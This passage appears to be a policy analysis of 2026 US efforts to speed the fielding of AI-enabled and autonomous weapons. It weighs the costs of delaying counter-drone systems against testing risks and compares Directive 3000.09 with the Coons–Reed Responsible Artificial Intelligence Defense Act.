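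House and Senate negotiators voiced concern about the staff cuts in a statement accompanying a spending bill, and provided about $18 million more for testing than the White House requested, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. The statement was not legally binding. The Arms Control Association reported that the Pentagon's next budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

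### Orders to move faster

The White House memorandum of June 2026, which ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, also directs national security agencies to speed up their use of AI and remove unnecessary barriers to it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a shift from putting caution first to putting speed first. That fairly describes the memorandum's priorities, but it also requires agencies to apply "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which goes further than testing a vehicle within its operational design domain.

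The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. It also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Good standard methods would help every programme and partly make up for the smaller test office. But the memorandum sets no pass mark, and officials need to publish the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn whether the methods contain one.

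Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 5 November 2026 changes incentives more than standards. Officials must report each delay or denial to a joint task force as a "risk of inaction", so a reviewer who asks for another month of trials creates a record that superiors can use against them. Vincent also quotes Hegseth's promise that "self-imposed restrictions" will not delay protection against drones.

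The Pentagon is also reorganising the people who buy and use these weapons. In July 2026, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems. In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to address what *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) described as an acquisition system that can't keep up with technology. A memorandum of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Such a command needs legislation, but according to the memorandum, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

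The command's mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" large numbers of cheap unmanned systems. A single headquarters could improve testing, since the services could pool their failure reports and stop repeating one another's trials. But its leaders will also be under pressure to show how many drones they have fielded, so they will need someone outside the command to tell them when a drone isn't ready.

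### What delay costs

Supporters of these changes make the serious argument that delay also kills people. An army that spends a year testing a counter-drone gun leaves its troops without it for that year. The drone attack at Tower 22 showed that a missing or hesitant defence can be deadly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises "the lagging pace of acquisitions" of innovative technologies and slowness in learning from recent wars. The enemy may also change its drones before a long trial ends, so the results may no longer apply.

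How much this matters depends on the harm people would suffer while they wait. Suppose drones kill two soldiers a month at a group of overseas bases, and a new gun would prevent those deaths. Six more soldiers would die during another three months of trials. Suppose also that there is a one in five chance the gun has a flaw that would make it shoot down a friendly helicopter with ten people on board, and that the trials would find the flaw four times in five. The trials would then save an average of 1.6 lives, so the commander should take the gun now. At a base in the United States where drones have so far only taken pictures, a three-month delay would probably cause no deaths, and the same trials are well worth doing.

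Vincent describes the November memorandum as part of a response to drones over US bases, where the main fear has been surveillance. On those figures, the argument for speed is weakest at these bases, yet officials are applying it there. An attack on a base is possible, though, and a swarm that destroyed aircraft on the ground would strengthen that argument.

The case against hurrying is also stronger for learned software than this example suggests. A manufacturing fault might affect the trigger of one gun in a hundred, but a network that mistakes a certain helicopter for a drone will make the same mistake in all hundred. An enemy who finds a blind spot can exploit it in every gun at once, and the army may not be able to retrain and retest the network quickly enough. Mistakes can also take a weapon out of use, as happened to Patriot in 2003.

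Commanders can sometimes field a weapon while still testing it. They could field the counter-drone gun at once but allow it to fire only at objects smaller than any helicopter, in airspace that friendly pilots have been told to avoid, and relax these limits as the trials go on. The size limit would need its own short trial to show that the gun's radar can measure size reliably. Officials could also record the risk of acting too soon next to the "risk of inaction", which would take almost no effort.

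### The Coons and Reed bill

In June 2026, three days after the White House memorandum, Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a bill that would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would make it US policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with continuous and rigorous human oversight. It would prohibit using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and would bar autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgement.

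Although much of the wording comes from the directive, the bill would be stricter in some respects and looser in others:

| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | Coons and Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The secretary of defense | Congress |
| Semi-autonomous weapons with AI | Trials, but no senior review | Probably a review, as an "artificial intelligence capability" |
| First review | Three officials, before formal development | One official, before prototyping or formal development |
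| Review before fielding | Three officials | One official, who consults the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| How long an approval lasts | Until a substantial change | Three years, and it also covers "substantially similar" variants |
| Legal review | Not waivable | An official may waive the updated review in a conflict or for a compelling national interest |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Must still pass the trials | Exempt from the bill's testing rules as well |

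The bill's most valuable change for learned weapons is its wider coverage. Under the directive, a missile with a learned seeker needs no senior review if an operator selects the target, but the bill would still cover the seeker's AI. It would also require the director of operational test and evaluation to ensure that every covered system is properly tested, regardless of how the department buys it or whether it is on the oversight list. That would include the AI-enabled weapons among the 95 or so fast-track programmes that the list left out in February. The director's office has 46 staff and could hardly do this work, so the requirement would achieve little without more money.

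The three-year approval suits a frozen model better than one that developers keep retraining. A seeker retrained monthly would go through 36 versions before its approval expired. The bill requires appropriate tests after changes, but it copies the directive's ambiguous rules on operating states and critical safety features.

The bill's treatment of waivers and exemptions is surprisingly loose. It would let the under secretary for research and engineering temporarily waive an updated legal review "for longer than one year". That is a long time for a temporary waiver, and the wording may be a drafting error. The exemptions for defensive weapons would also cover the bill's testing requirements, although the directive's requirements would still apply unless the department changed them.

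The bill sorts weapons into two levels of "human judgment", according to whether a failure would pose a low or a moderate to high risk to life. But the duties it sets don't differ between the levels, so the labels don't settle how much judgement is appropriate. The bill comes closer to a real standard of risk in another exemption, for weapons that no human continuously monitors. The secretary would first have to find such a weapon safer and more reliable than approved alternatives under continuous human supervision, a test that has the usual problems of comparative requirements. Any of the congressional defence committees could then block the exemption by objecting within 30 days.

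The Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the proposal into its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June, with the support of its Republican majority. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's version adds a repository for failures and near misses and requires systems to record how they select targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon would also have to share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. Lawmakers could then compare failures across programmes, as aviation regulators do, though the public might not see them.

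The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its own directive with many of the same issues in mind, but leaves the details to the department. Congress had not passed the defence bill by early December 2026. Coons and Reed's text sets no maximum error rate for any weapon, but it would have a working group write safety standards for autonomy and AI, and those standards could include one.
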